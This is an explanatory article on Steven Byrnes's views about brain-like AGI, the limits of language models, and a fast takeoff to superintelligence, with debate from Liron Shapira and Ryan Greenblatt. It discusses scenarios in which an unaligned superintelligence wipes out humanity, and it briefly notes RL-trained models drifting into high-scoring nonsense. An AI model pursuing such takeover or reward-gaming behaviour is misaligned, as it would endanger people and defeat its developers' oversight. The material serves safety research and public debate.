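# Steven Byrnes on Doom Debates: brain-like AGI, fast takeoff and alignment

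## The interview and the kind of AI it is about

Steven Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher who believes that the most dangerous kind of AI does not exist yet. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will never be able to wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves. He expects researchers to find a different kind of AI that learns by the same methods as the human brain. He thinks this AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability with very little computing power and very little further research, perhaps 30 person-years or less. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make it care whether people live or die. Byrnes made this case in two long posts in June 2025 and discussed it that August on Doom Debates, a podcast about the risk that AI destroys humanity.

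### The speakers and the dates

Byrnes took a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, did a postdoc at Harvard and spent six years at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory. Since 2021 he has worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), at first independently and now at the Astera Institute. He became interested in neuroscience around 2019, when he heard Jeff Hawkins on a podcast. Hawkins, who writes about the brain and hopes to build AGI from what he learns, claimed that the whole cortex (the brain's wrinkled outer sheet) runs more or less one learning algorithm. Byrnes doubted that Hawkins was close to working out the algorithm, but he found the general idea plausible, and nobody in AI safety seemed to be asking what would follow if it were true. So he taught himself neuroscience. His previous hobby had also involved independent study. He wrote a blog on cold fusion, reading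 the proponents' papers over four years and 29 posts before concluding that the mainstream was right to dismiss them.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues for a sudden jump to superintelligence ("foom"). *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that the resulting AI would be very hard to align, meaning to give goals acceptable to its makers. He published both on 23 June 2025. Liron and Byrnes (2025) posted their conversation about them, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom*, on the forum LessWrong on 5 August. Byrnes returned to Doom Debates in March 2026 for *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (2026). He told Shapira that he had by then moved from the neuroscience of human social instincts to the more general question of how a learning machine's goals depend on what its programmers reward.

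The host, Liron Shapira, is a technology entrepreneur and a member of Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In the August episode, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he told his audience that he agreed with "virtually one hundred percent" of Byrnes's claims. Byrnes is more pessimistic, putting the chance of catastrophe from AI, or P(doom), at roughly 90 percent, while Shapira has put his own at about 50 percent and slowly rising. The interview is closer to an exposition than a debate. Shapira presses hard only on whether LLMs have a ceiling and leaves most of the rest unchallenged.

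### How a language model learns

An LLM is a very large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network text, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. They repeat this over what Byrnes describes as tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. The resulting network can continue almost any text roughly as a person might have.

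In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. It doesn't need a right answer to copy. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. A teaching page from the Gureckis Lab, a university research group, gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its designers can base the reward on the number of objects it has put away and add a little for keeping the battery charged.

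AI companies apply RL to pretrained networks in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the model's answers up or down, developers train a second model to predict those marks, and its predictions serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automated check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers limit how far RLHF can move the network from its pretrained state. Byrnes told Shapira that without such limits, the model tends to drift into high-scoring nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over.

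Byrnes regards today's LLMs as mainly imitators of human writing, with reinforcement learning playing a much smaller part. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with a hard mathematical proof and some partly made-up numbers. An untrained network might produce the correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1 percent, RLHF to 1 percent and RLVR to 30 percent. The last step makes the model useful to a user, but pretraining multiplied the probability by 10⁴⁷ and the later steps together multiplied it by only 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining therefore accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement. Byrnes's own round figure for the share of imitation is 99 percent. These are guesses from mid-2025, and he added that the rule of thumb might fail if companies scaled up RLVR far enough.

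### Two parts of the brain

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. He gives his fullest account in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series that he last revised in January 2026.

The part of the brain that Byrnes calls the Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. It includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure deep beneath the cortex. Genes supply the learning algorithms and the general layout, but the connections start out effectively random, like the numbers in an untrained neural network. Early in life, the subsystem's output, perhaps a twitch, is useless to the animal. Everything an adult knows about the world, including what soy sauce and debt are, comes from learning in this subsystem.

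The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and it holds rules that evolution built into the genome. Byrnes compares them to what programmers call business logic, such as the lines in a tax program that attach a certain form if the company is in Texas. Roughly, the brain's rules are to raise goosebumps when the body is cold and, when it is underfed, to produce hunger, dull pain and start rewarding the cortex for getting food. The last of these matters for AI because the Steering Subsystem, among its other jobs, supplies the reward for the brain's reinforcement learning. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason a squirrel's cortex learns to do things that are useful for a squirrel and a human's cortex learns to do things that are useful for a human, although the two learning algorithms are vaguely alike. Similarly, the same machine-learning algorithm can master chess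 or Go, depending on the data and reward it gets.

Byrnes uses the example of a mouse under attack from the air to explain why a brain needs both. A dark shape expanding in the upper part of the mouse's view often means a diving bird, and a mouse that had to learn this from experience would die before it could use what it learned. So the genome needs to connect the sight directly to running away. That connection cannot go through the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns from scratch and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent expanding dark shapes. The mouse therefore has a second, cruder visual system in its brainstem. The mouse also needs a learning system, because genes cannot encode things like the smell of a particular tree or where this year's predators live.

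The split also affects how hard it is to make a brain more intelligent. The telencephalon, which overlaps with most of the Learning Subsystem, fills 87 percent of a human brain, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's and 22 percent of a frog's. Byrnes told Shapira that enlarging the telencephalon takes much less evolutionary design than adding new reflexes, just as engineers can make a language model ten times bigger without writing ten times as much code.

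### Opening a window

To show Shapira how the parts work together, Byrnes used the example of a person sitting in a room who has the idea to open the window.

The idea comes from the cortex, which builds a model of the world over a lifetime by predicting what it will see, hear and feel. The striatum then guesses whether the idea is good, using connections shaped by what has and has not been rewarding in the past. If the guess is favourable, the person stands up and opens the window. If not, the idea goes no further. The hypothalamus and brainstem then provide what Byrnes calls ground truth. If an icy wind blows in, the Steering Subsystem registers cold, though it has no concept of a window. Its signal corrects the striatum, which rates the same idea lower on the next winter evening. Byrnes compares the striatum to a teaching assistant who grades the homework, and the brainstem to a professor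 who steps in when the assistant has missed something bad.

Engineers know this arrangement as actor-critic reinforcement learning. The actor proposes (here the cortex), the critic evaluates (the striatum), and the reward function (the hypothalamus and brainstem) keeps the critic honest. "Model-based" means that the system can use a model of the world to judge a plan before carrying it out. In a common textbook version the critic's estimate is a number, V, for all the reward still to come. After each step the algorithm changes the old estimate by a fraction of

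r + γV(new) − V(old),

where r is the reward that has just arrived and γ, a number slightly below one, makes distant rewards count for less. A pleasant surprise pushes the estimate up and a disappointment pushes it down.

Byrnes uses the term more broadly than textbooks do. In his account, the Steering Subsystem can also override the striatum immediately, so almost any thought a person has while in pain will seem bad. He also suspects that the brain separates two kinds of learning that an LLM combines. Pretraining and RLHF adjust the same network by the same procedure, whereas in the brain, prediction errors may change certain connections in the cortex while reward changes the striatum.

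### How far neuroscientists would agree

When Shapira introduced the two-part model as one of Byrnes's core discoveries, Byrnes corrected him, saying it was a synthesis of what others had already said. Hawkins, the AI researcher Dileep George and Elon Musk all give similar accounts. The model also resembles the "triune brain" theory of the 1960s and 70s, in which a reptilian core, a limbic system and a neocortex evolved one on top of another. Byrnes calls that theory rubbish. In his version, both subsystems go back at least to the first vertebrates, half a billion years ago, and have grown more elaborate together since.

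Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises the model as a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature, though its writer had proposed a related idea in 2016 and so was already sympathetic. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker hold nearly the opposite view, that evolution gave the cortex specialised abilities from the start. Byrnes told Shapira that he would probably fail a neuroscience quiz because his answers would contradict the textbooks. For example, the usual account is that the cerebellum coordinates movement, but Byrnes thinks it is a general-purpose predictor that compensates for slow nerves by guessing what a signal will be a fraction of a second later.

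Byrnes could be wrong about the cerebellum without weakening his argument about AI, because he considers that part of the brain unimportant for AGI. The argument depends far more on his claim about the cortex. If Pinker's side is right, human intelligence depends on a great deal of inherited machinery, and engineers who found the brain's learning algorithm would still have most of the work left to do.

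### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes's test case for AGI in *Foom & Doom 1* is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Brain-like AGI is AI that can do what people and human societies do, such as inventing science from nothing, and does so with the same algorithmic tricks as the brain.

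Nobody knows what those tricks are. The human cortex consists of some 100 million repeating units, most with about six layers, and Byrnes counts dozens of competing theories about what the layers do. The simulations based on these theories are only toy models. The idea is hard to test because no one can yet write down or run such an algorithm, though the human brain shows that one is possible.

Byrnes is clearer about what he does not mean by brain-like AGI. He does not mean whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular person's brain into a computer. He has in mind only the learning algorithm, which would start out knowing nothing. He also excludes spiking neural networks, which imitate neurons in more detail than he has in mind, down to their electrical pulses, and evolutionary search, in which a computer breeds programs by mutation and selection until one turns out intelligent.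 Brain-like AGI would still be machine learning, but the closest relative he names is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games by building its own model of each game and using it to plan. He thinks that, in terms of safety, brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero than with any LLM.

It need not have human goals either. The programmers would write the reward function and could put in whatever they liked, including a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Byrnes expects that some innate drives, such as curiosity, are necessary for intelligence to develop at all. But he argues that compassion and guilt are not necessary, because high-functioning sociopaths understand the world well without the usual social instincts.

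Byrnes says brain-like AGI is a scenario worth planning for and the most likely one, and that it may even be the only practical route to AGI. He compares it to the fast Fourier transform, a shortcut for breaking a signal into its frequencies, which mathematicians kept reinventing because it is the best way to do the job.

By the second episode, Shapira had come to dislike the term. A couple of weeks of serious work with AI coding agents had given him the impression that LLMs were acquiring the full power of the human brain, and he suggested that today's systems might already be surprisingly brain-like. Byrnes replied that he distinguishes what an AI can do from the algorithms that give it those abilities, and that he uses "brain-like" to describe the algorithms.

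## Why he expects language models to stall, and how that has fared

Byrnes cares about the algorithm because he thinks it limits what a language model can ever do. When an LLM makes a clever move, he asks where it came from. For today's LLMs, his answer is nearly always that people make that move in similar circumstances. He thinks this explains both why LLMs are good at so many things and why they will never be able to do some of the things people do.

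### Copying without wanting to

In pretraining, the observation that the next letter in a document was "a" turns directly into the behaviour of writing "a" there. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this a "magical transmutation", because Byrnes thinks nothing like it happens in a brain. Someone who listens to a sentence gets better at predicting sounds. But to say the sentence, she has to send commands to her larynx and tongue, and there is no simple way to convert predicted sounds into those commands.

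People imitate each other only when something motivates them. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does. A pretrained LLM copies both people without any motive. Critics would prefer to call the book titles that LLMs make up "confabulation", but Byrnes finds "hallucination" reasonable for a system that writes whatever it expects to see.

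### Counting in bits

Byrnes measures each training stage's contribution in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of success. In his made-up example of the hard proof, pretraining supplies about 156 bits, RLHF 3.3 and RLVR 4.9.

He returned to the subject in July 2026 with a post called *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. In its example, imitation contributes 322 bits and RLVR contributes 10, and those 10 bits raise the chance of success from 0.1 percent to 90 percent. He wrote that RLVR's role is large but imitation's is far larger.

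Pretraining's huge share of the bits is less informative than it looks. A random network has almost no chance of writing even one grammatical paragraph, so most of the bits in any long answer go toward producing language at all. One reader of the post objected that some bits matter far more than others. In the reader's view, pretraining teaches a model facts such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while RL may shape its general reasoning and goals, which take up few bits and matter most. Byrnes broadly agreed but replied that goals come partly from pretraining too. A model that has only read text will continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, that expectation can become an action.

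Some of his evidence doesn't depend on invented numbers. In pretraining the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in RLVR it may work for many minutes and receive a single verdict. He estimates that even if RLVR used half the computing power, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. He also cites 2025 experiments by Yue and colleagues, in which models without RLVR could usually solve the same problems as models with it, given up to about a thousand attempts. In addition, LLMs' chain of thought, the notes they write to themselves while reasoning, is still mostly readable. RLVR rewards the final answer and does nothing to keep the notes in English, so Byrnes would expect them to drift into gibberish if it had transformed the model.

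However, Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that long RL training let models solve problems that the originals never solved, however often they tried. Byrnes was not persuaded, because better judgement at every step can look like a new ability. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10 percent of the time will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will succeed in 36 percent of them. He is probably right about the mechanism, but the trained model can still solve problems that the original could not have solved in any practical number of attempts. He also concedes that all these experiments used older, open models and may not describe the best current ones.

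In their second conversation, Shapira described RLVR as a "thin layer" of consequentialism (choosing actions for their results) on top of an imitator. Byrnes accepted the description and said companies were "sprinkling" a little of it on.

### What an imitator cannot learn

If LLMs get their abilities mainly from human text, Byrnes expects them to do best where people have already supplied the concepts. If they get some from RLVR, they should also do well where a computer can check the answer. Software debugging meets both conditions, and LLMs are very good at it. He doubts that checkable answers alone can take an LLM into a subject far from anything people have thought about, though in July 2026 he called the question open and said he had seen no demonstration. He accepts that RL can in principle build knowledge on that scale, because AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, surpassed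 everything centuries of human players had worked out after 72 hours of training. He thinks nobody has yet done the same with an LLM.

His more important objection is about continual learning. An LLM keeps most of what it knows in its weights, the numbers that training sets. The weights stop changing when training ends, so anything new has to fit in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once. Byrnes thinks an LLM might come up with an important new mathematical concept if existing knowledge had brought it to the verge of one, but he doesn't think it could then play with the concept for months and build further concepts on top. He also counts it as continual learning when a person who packs groceries every day gradually gets a feel for how things fit in a bag.

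Byrnes asked Shapira to imagine millions of LLMs in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. Humanity began in roughly that position, and it invented language and science and built a hundred-trillion-dollar economy. He thinks the LLMs would invent nothing comparable.

In a smaller thought experiment, closer to something a company could try, developers would train an LLM on data with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer directly. In the discussion under his March 2026 post, *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes predicted that the model would fail.

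His reason is the way an LLM reads. To produce each token, it sends the text through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass, results can move only upwards. In linear algebra, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes argues that a model meeting all these ideas for the first time in a textbook would run out of layers before it reached the last of them. It would start the next token with the same weights, so the textbook would be as unintelligible as before. A human student would also start out baffled, but her brain would change as she read, and after some weeks the same sentences would make sense.

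One reader replied that the model can write as it goes. The top layer's result can be written out as a word, which the bottom layer reads on the next pass, so the number of steps has no fixed limit. Byrnes answered that such notes would only add to the textbook, and the model would understand them no better than the rest of it. The reader agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought that RL might teach a future one to write explanations suited to its own way of reading. The reader also doubted that automating AI research would require so many new concepts, since the field still has plenty of easy improvements to find. Another reader found Byrnes's argument convincing. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes made the prediction.

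### Retraining every few days

An AI company could avoid the problem of frozen weights by updating them. Shapira suggested a process that monitors an LLM at work, records notes and retrains the model on them about twice a week. He thought this might make up for whatever LLMs still lacked.

The argument about layers doesn't apply here, because retraining changes the weights. Byrnes replied that in a field the AIs had just invented, there would be no human text to imitate. They would have to produce their own data, and something would have to decide which of their ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks that keeping whatever led to good results might work, but that the model would gradually lose the decent behaviour it had picked up from people. If the ideas were chosen in some other way, he expects the models to get "dumber and dumber". He admitted that he found this hard to discuss, because he had to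 make up a version of continual learning that he does not believe is possible.

For most jobs, this reply seems weaker than the argument about layers. Shapira, who was learning about home repairs after moving house, pointed out that everything he needed was already in a book. Similarly, an LLM that retrained on its experience of one office would rarely have to invent a new field.

Researchers are also working on faster ways to put new knowledge into the weights. A reader of the March post brought up Doc-to-LoRA, a method Sakana AI published in February 2026. It trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small adjustment to the LLM's weights. Byrnes called such ideas cool but said they were not "real" continual learning. In the post itself, he argued only that a model cannot become a continual learner by imitating one, and he warned readers not to take this as proof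 that LLMs can never reach superintelligence.

Shapira also objected more generally that every mathematical proof uses the same few rules of inference, so a system that has learned to reason as people do may already have all the parts it needs. He added that LLMs were achieving something major every couple of weeks, and he expected this to continue. Byrnes answered that they would find out.

### The prediction and its dates

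Byrnes's test is whether an AI can found a company and take it to a billion dollars a year without human help. *Foom & Doom 1* explains this condition by imagining people with the limitations of current AIs. They could do parts of the work of running a company, but unlike real people, they would need angels to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project on course. Byrnes wrote that LLMs would never manage such projects, whatever companies added to them, and that they would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He asserted this without arguing for it, said he could be wrong, and encouraged others to plan for that case.

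In June 2025, he expected brain-like AGI in "probably 5–25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, but added "who knows really". That August he told Shapira that he did not expect it in 2025 or 2026. He also said he didn't know what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was "smoking" to expect AIs to do Nobel-level original research in 2027.

By the 2026 episode, Byrnes had stopped saying that LLMs would plateau, because the word wrongly implied that they would stop improving at everything. Chess engines, he pointed out, keep getting better at chess. He now claimed that LLMs would never match a human brain in certain respects. He said that he had never had a strong view on how far they would get but that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have guessed too low. When Shapira asked whether AI would replace 80 percent of salaried jobs within a few years, Byrnes bet against it without much confidence.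 He also guessed that a coding agent would do worse than he would in a complicated programming language that he had spent a year inventing and kept off the internet.

Shapira compared the present to the age of aeroplanes, which fly well but need air to push against. No improvement to a wing will take an aeroplane to the Moon, because reaching space takes a rocket. Byrnes liked the comparison and added that a heat tile, which protects a spacecraft on re-entry, does nothing for an aeroplane. He worries that researchers are already making parts for the rocket and that everyone ignores the parts because they don't improve LLMs.

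The comparison also shows why his view has become hard to test. In July 2026 he still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs cannot, "not now and not ever", but he found it "tricky" to turn this into predictions about what LLMs will do. He was confident that they could not wipe out humanity and go on to invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy. He only leaned towards thinking that they could not wipe out humanity if they did not have to survive afterwards.

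### The evidence of 2026

The evaluation group METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In the 2026 episode, Shapira said METR's charts had reached several hours, perhaps even fourteen, though he warned that the test was running out of hard tasks and the top figure might not be exact. Byrnes said LLMs were much better at what people do in minutes, or perhaps hours, than at what takes them days, weeks or months. Fourteen hours is nearly two working days, so the charts were already at the edge of the range where he said LLMs do worse. However, an AI can finish a two-day task without learning anything that lasts. Byrnes also warned against generalising from coding, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training material and have worked especially hard on coding.

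The mathematics is harder to reconcile with his view. In June 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to answer people who say that if a much better kind of AI existed, someone would have found it. He wrote that nobody had found a proof of the hypothesis either, despite the offer of a million dollars and eternal fame. He imagined an opponent replying that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions on it, and answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily."

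Seventeen months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed it. Claude is an LLM (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), so the result did not come from a new kind of AI.

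Byrnes can no longer use this example, but his point still partly holds, because the proof took 167 years to find. The result also partly supports his imagined opponent, because it came soon after AI companies turned their resources to mathematics. Byrnes had also suggested that the missing idea might look simple once found, as many proofs do, but so far this one does not. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

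The proof is too long for anyone to read, which also makes it difficult to tell whether Claude went beyond existing human concepts. In July, Byrnes had argued that language models had not done so in earlier cases. He wrote that mathematicians who study an LLM's result can usually follow it with ideas they already have, whereas a beginner needs years to learn a new field. He was thinking mainly of a result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. He found the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture more puzzling, because nobody had released the model's reasoning. Alpöge had obtained that result too, using Claude Fable 5 on 19 July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

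Alpöge's own account suggests that the proof combined existing ideas. According to the summary in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In Byrnes's terms, Alpöge was the angel, though people in that role may be doing less. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, but found a different new result along the way, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

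*The Month AI Conquered Math*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that his company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Byrnes would put the limit in the same place, since building new branches is roughly what the sealed box would require. That is a much higher standard than most people had in mind in 2025 when they heard that LLMs would plateau.

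For evidence from more ordinary work, Byrnes relies on users' reports. In the discussion under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he wrote that some people doing very innovative work find that LLMs get confused and fall back on ideas from their training data. He also thought it widely agreed that LLMs do best on self-contained tasks that people have done many times before. He wrote that they fail more often in a company's private code, which has many peculiar, interdependent parts and is not on the internet. His theory predicts all of this, but the reports are second-hand and may date quickly. He told Shapira about a lawyer who had not been impressed by LLMs, then added that the conversation was "whole months ago". He said he did not know whether the remaining gaps would soon close or showed something that LLMs are unfit to do.

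## Why he expects a fast takeoff from little compute and little research

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly rather than through slow, visible progress. His views on the limits of LLMs don't imply this on their own, but he also thinks that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm, that running this algorithm takes little computing power, and that once researchers have it working well enough to impress anyone, they will have little research left to do.

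### A simple core

*Foom & Doom 1* calls the missing ingredient a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that it exists. If the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere, understanding one patch would mean understanding most of the rest. The brain's design must also fit in the genome, whose three billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, only part of which concerns the brain. Evolution changed rather little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without any redesign of the brain.

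One commenter replied that the genome is compressed and that machinery in the cell and the womb may supply part of the design. Byrnes answered that the genome also specifies that machinery. He considers the uniform cortex a stronger argument than the size of the genome. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the whole brain before superintelligence arrives, because much of it does jobs an AI doesn't need, such as choosing which muscles to contract to vomit.

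If there is such a core, one AI design could learn any job, and Byrnes thinks nobody will have to adapt it to each industry. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do this adapting, and researchers who focus on LLMs assume that AIs will eventually do it. Eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves within hours. To prepare an LLM to run a restaurant, he would expect developers to collect restaurateurs' emails or build a simulated restaurant, which no human owner has needed. A commenter thought the need for such preparation would hardly affect the speed of takeoff if AIs could do it quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed that this would follow, but said the preparation is often slow or expensive, and sometimes impossible because the data does not exist.

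Other readers doubted that the cortex has any major secrets left. One quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and AI, as saying machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader added that several newer network designs match the transformer, the standard design for LLMs, without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains now come from scale. Another reader answered that the designs may share a limit because they share an approach. A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On that view, LLMs lack the parts outside the cortex, and AGI would be an LLM with some additions.

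Byrnes, by contrast, calls the cortex the "secret sauce" and says that LLM developers already know the useful tricks in the other parts, such as learning from errors in predicted reward. This disagreement matters a lot for takeoff, because additions to an LLM would probably come one at a time, from closely watched companies. It is also hard to settle, because nobody understands the cortex. Byrnes can therefore say that its algorithm is undiscovered, but nobody can rule out that engineers have already found much of it.

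He concedes that a very profitable invention seldom goes undiscovered for years after it becomes possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

### A few chips

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take at most a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. He doesn't defend the figure in the post, and says it comes largely from his opinions about what the brain computes and how.

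It is possible to check what the figure would mean. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². An H100, a common data-centre chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so ten of them would need

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days.

Large training runs tend to reach only about 40 percent of peak speed, which would bring the training time to two months. Byrnes himself expects training to take "maybe a couple weeks" and assumes that an AI could learn at least a hundred times faster than a child. Learning a hundred times faster would compress twenty years into ten weeks, so finishing in two weeks would require learning about five hundred times faster.

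Another commenter put the brain's computing over a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times as much. Ten H100s would need almost a year at peak speed to do that many. But the commenter estimated that the whole run would cost roughly $200,000 and expected this to fall to $30,000 within five years. Even if Byrnes's estimate were 15 times too low, a small company could still afford the training.

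Memory is a bigger problem for the single graphics card. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. One reader calculated that at one byte per synapse, the model would need 100 terabytes, whereas a top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. Even a model with a hundredth as many connections, stored at two bits each, would need 250 gigabytes. Byrnes has argued elsewhere that most of the detail in living cells does no useful computing. Engineers need 22 parameters to describe a real transistor, but in a computer it is just a switch. That might explain why a synapse needs few bits, but not why an AI could do without most of the synapses. Ten H100s, which together hold about 800 gigabytes, look more plausible than one gaming card, and Byrnes says he expects researchers to use at least that many.

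### Thirty person-years

Byrnes expects only the last part of the research to take little work. He thinks it will be hard to bring a new kind of AI to the point where it matters, meaning that it helps with research, opens up large new markets or is at least visibly intelligent. From there, he thinks superintelligence is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research away. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years he finds in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs take over AI research and reach superintelligence.

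Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because he thinks brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, without the head start that LLMs get from imitation. As evidence that brains do not depend on copying, he cites deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language and invented a sign language with its own grammar. An algorithm that could reach human level this way should be able to continue past it. He says any obstacle to superintelligence he can think of would also have kept the AI from doing anything impressive.

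Developers could then improve on the brain in obvious ways, by making the AI bigger and faster, giving it more curiosity and less interest in gossip, and copying it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that takeoff will be gradual, usually replies to this kind of argument that if such improvements are easy, developers will make them early to compensate for whatever the AI still lacks, so progress will be smooth. Byrnes answers that smooth progress would require a bottleneck that allows impressive results but holds off superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what it would be. He adds that neuroscientists have already published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, so once researchers understood the outline, they could look up the rest.

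He therefore expects brain-like AGI to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both thresholds, perhaps in the same week. The resulting system would not know everything, and might need a day to read up on cryptocurrency, for example. But at its speed, a day would amount to months or years of thinking, and by the end it would know more than any human expert.

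### Two ways to go fast

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rough formula for the speed of takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how strongly the AI resists improvement.

*AI 2027* also has a fast takeoff, but in that scenario improving LLMs keeps getting harder, and progress speeds up because AIs join the research and the effort grows even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once researchers have the right algorithm, so a few people making an ordinary effort would be enough. Speed here is effort divided by recalcitrance, so, with invented numbers, 1,000 units of effort against a recalcitrance of 100 give the same speed as 10 units against a recalcitrance of 1.

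This is why Byrnes's fast takeoff does not need recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design better AIs, though he thinks it could happen and would shorten the last stretch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the "foom" scenario, has given it a much larger role. In Byrnes's view, the critical stage will be over by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, because such an AI will be excellent at everything else too.

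### Weaker versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed objection in the comments. He expects a weak and wasteful version of any new method to come before the efficient one. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster would train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He expects the slow step to be getting from an algorithm that needs a thousand times the brain's computing power to one that needs only as much as the brain. He doesn't think a simple core would make this step quick, because modern LLMs took years of work even though he thinks a 30-page guide could explain their core.

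Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. But he thinks the bad versions will go unnoticed outside the field, because LLMs will already be better at everything they can do. He also thinks it may take only a few person-years of work to get from the last bad version to superintelligence.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with LLMs, or to train it on a lot of human text, which would make progress more gradual. Byrnes doubts this would help. He imagines a woman whose brain has a module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard people say in the same situation, including things she doesn't understand, and he thinks she would learn less than before. Greenblatt replied that people do learn from one another, and that developers only need to find some way to use the data, whether or not the brain uses it that way.

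Greenblatt pointed out that Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimated that AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, going from a skilled amateur to clearly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more computing. For AI in general, he expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computing.

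Byrnes responded that LLMs are like the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and that brain-like AI is like AlphaGo and its successors, which overtook them. Greenblatt noticed that this comparison fits his own view better than Byrnes's. It implies that LLMs will automate much of human work first, and that a well-funded project will then surpass the best humans over a year or two. Byrnes had called the analogy imperfect, but it is hard to see how it supports a takeoff in a basement.

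Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3 percent. He defined it as a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This scenario is the extreme end of Byrnes's range, which extends to two years. Greenblatt gave about a 10 percent chance that, before AIs can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress. His takeoff estimate, six months to a few years, overlaps with Byrnes's. They disagree more about who will be in the lead and how much hardware takeoff will require.

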